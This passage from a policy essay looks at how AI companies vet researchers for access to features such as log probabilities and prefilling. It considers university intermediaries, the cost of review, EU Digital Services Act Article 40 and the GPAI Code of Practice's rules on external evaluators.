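A company that vets applicants for research access chooses who may criticise it. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into its programmes, and say that applicants without connections may never hear back. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and acknowledge that their sample is skewed. A company could exclude critics without openly rejecting them by leaving their applications unanswered.

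Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers instead of AI companies doing so. Each organisation would have its own API keys, choose who may use them, and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has already given researchers access to social media data with the University of Michigan as an intermediary. AI companies would still choose the partner organisations, however, and could leave out those more critical of them, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme, should help to choose the partners.

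Bucknall and Trager suggest a board to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each project. They say it should be independent of the company's own research, but the company could still appoint and pay its members. They also consider using an outside organisation, but warn that this could break competition law or concentrate power in the leading companies. An outside body would be more credible when judging applications from the company's critics, where the company's conflict of interest is greatest.

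Independent researchers could lose out under either arrangement. Universities can vouch for their staff, but a pseudonymous essayist like janus has no employer to do so. Foreign researchers face a similar problem if the approving body is national and can't easily check their institutions. Longpre and colleagues want the network to include international universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI, which works on open-source models. That would help people connected to these groups. Others could apply with a record of published work or ask an approved researcher to run their experiment, although the second option makes them dependent on a possible competitor.

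Vetting also makes results harder to replicate. If only 50 groups can read a model's log probabilities, everyone else has to trust their measurements. Publishing the raw numbers lets outsiders check the calculations but not whether the model returned those numbers. An approving body could require a second group to repeat important studies, and the company could keep the tested version available, as Bucknall and Trager recommend. Confidentiality agreements would complicate this because they could limit what researchers publish, as Bucknall and Trager accept, but a company has little reason to require one for a study that needs only log probabilities.

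### The cost to the company

The features cost little to provide, so most of the expense is staff time. If a company received 2,000 applications in a week, as Anthropic sometimes does for its research credits, reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,000 hours, a week's work for 25 people. Longpre and colleagues say that some companies already have a backlog of applications and have assigned few staff to it.

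Delegating the review to universities would move most of this work outside the company. Longpre and colleagues expect universities to accept it in return for wider participation in the research. Some universities may hesitate because they would also be responsible for misuse of their keys. For professional evaluations, Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact at the company and standard terms, to avoid negotiating every arrangement from the beginning.

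A company could reduce the work further by basing each check on the risk of the feature requested. Temperature control adds so little risk that the company could probably offer it to anyone with a verified account. Reviewers could then spend their time on the riskiest requests, such as those for versions of the model that don't refuse.

### What European law requires

The European Union already has a system of vetted access to data from online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the measures a service takes against them.

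A national regulator approves the researchers, so the company can't choose who studies it. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also publish their results free of charge. A company can object that a request would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way of providing the data.

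The detailed rules for these applications took effect only in October 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is already public. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. Companies may therefore resist giving access even when the law requires it, but a regulator can penalise them.

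Article 40 probably doesn't cover log probabilities or prefilling. It applies to online platforms and search engines, and an API for developers is neither, although a chatbot that searches the web might qualify. Even then, the article covers data, and prefilling is a way of operating the model. Researchers could perhaps request log probabilities that a company had already stored, but a request to run new experiments would be much harder to justify under the article.

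The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer. It describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The experts who led the drafting call the Code "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, so companies can comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission says the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code in 2025.

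According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must use qualified independent evaluators unless they can show that the model is as safe as one that has already met the standard, or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must get adequate access, and the Institute's summary gives activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards as examples.

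The Code covers log probabilities, since anyone with the complete logits can calculate them. But it gives logits only as an example of adequate access, so a company could argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need them. Charnock and colleagues read the Code's minimum requirement as black-box access, and place log probabilities under its higher "state of the art" standard. They base that placement partly on the fact that companies have provided log probabilities and sampling controls before. This precedent is weaker now that the companies have removed many of these features from their newest models.

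The Institute does not list prefilling among its examples. An evaluator could still argue that access isn't adequate without it, for instance when testing whether the released model continues a harmful answer. The company could reply that the version with the fewest safeguards already shows what the model can do. The evaluator would have the better argument if the test measured how well the safeguards work.

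There is little public evidence on how companies apply these rules. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, after the AI Act's rules for such models took effect. The Commission could not begin enforcing those rules until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

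The Code also helps only the evaluators that a company brings in to assess systemic risks. A university group that wants log probabilities for a calibration study can't use this provision to demand them.
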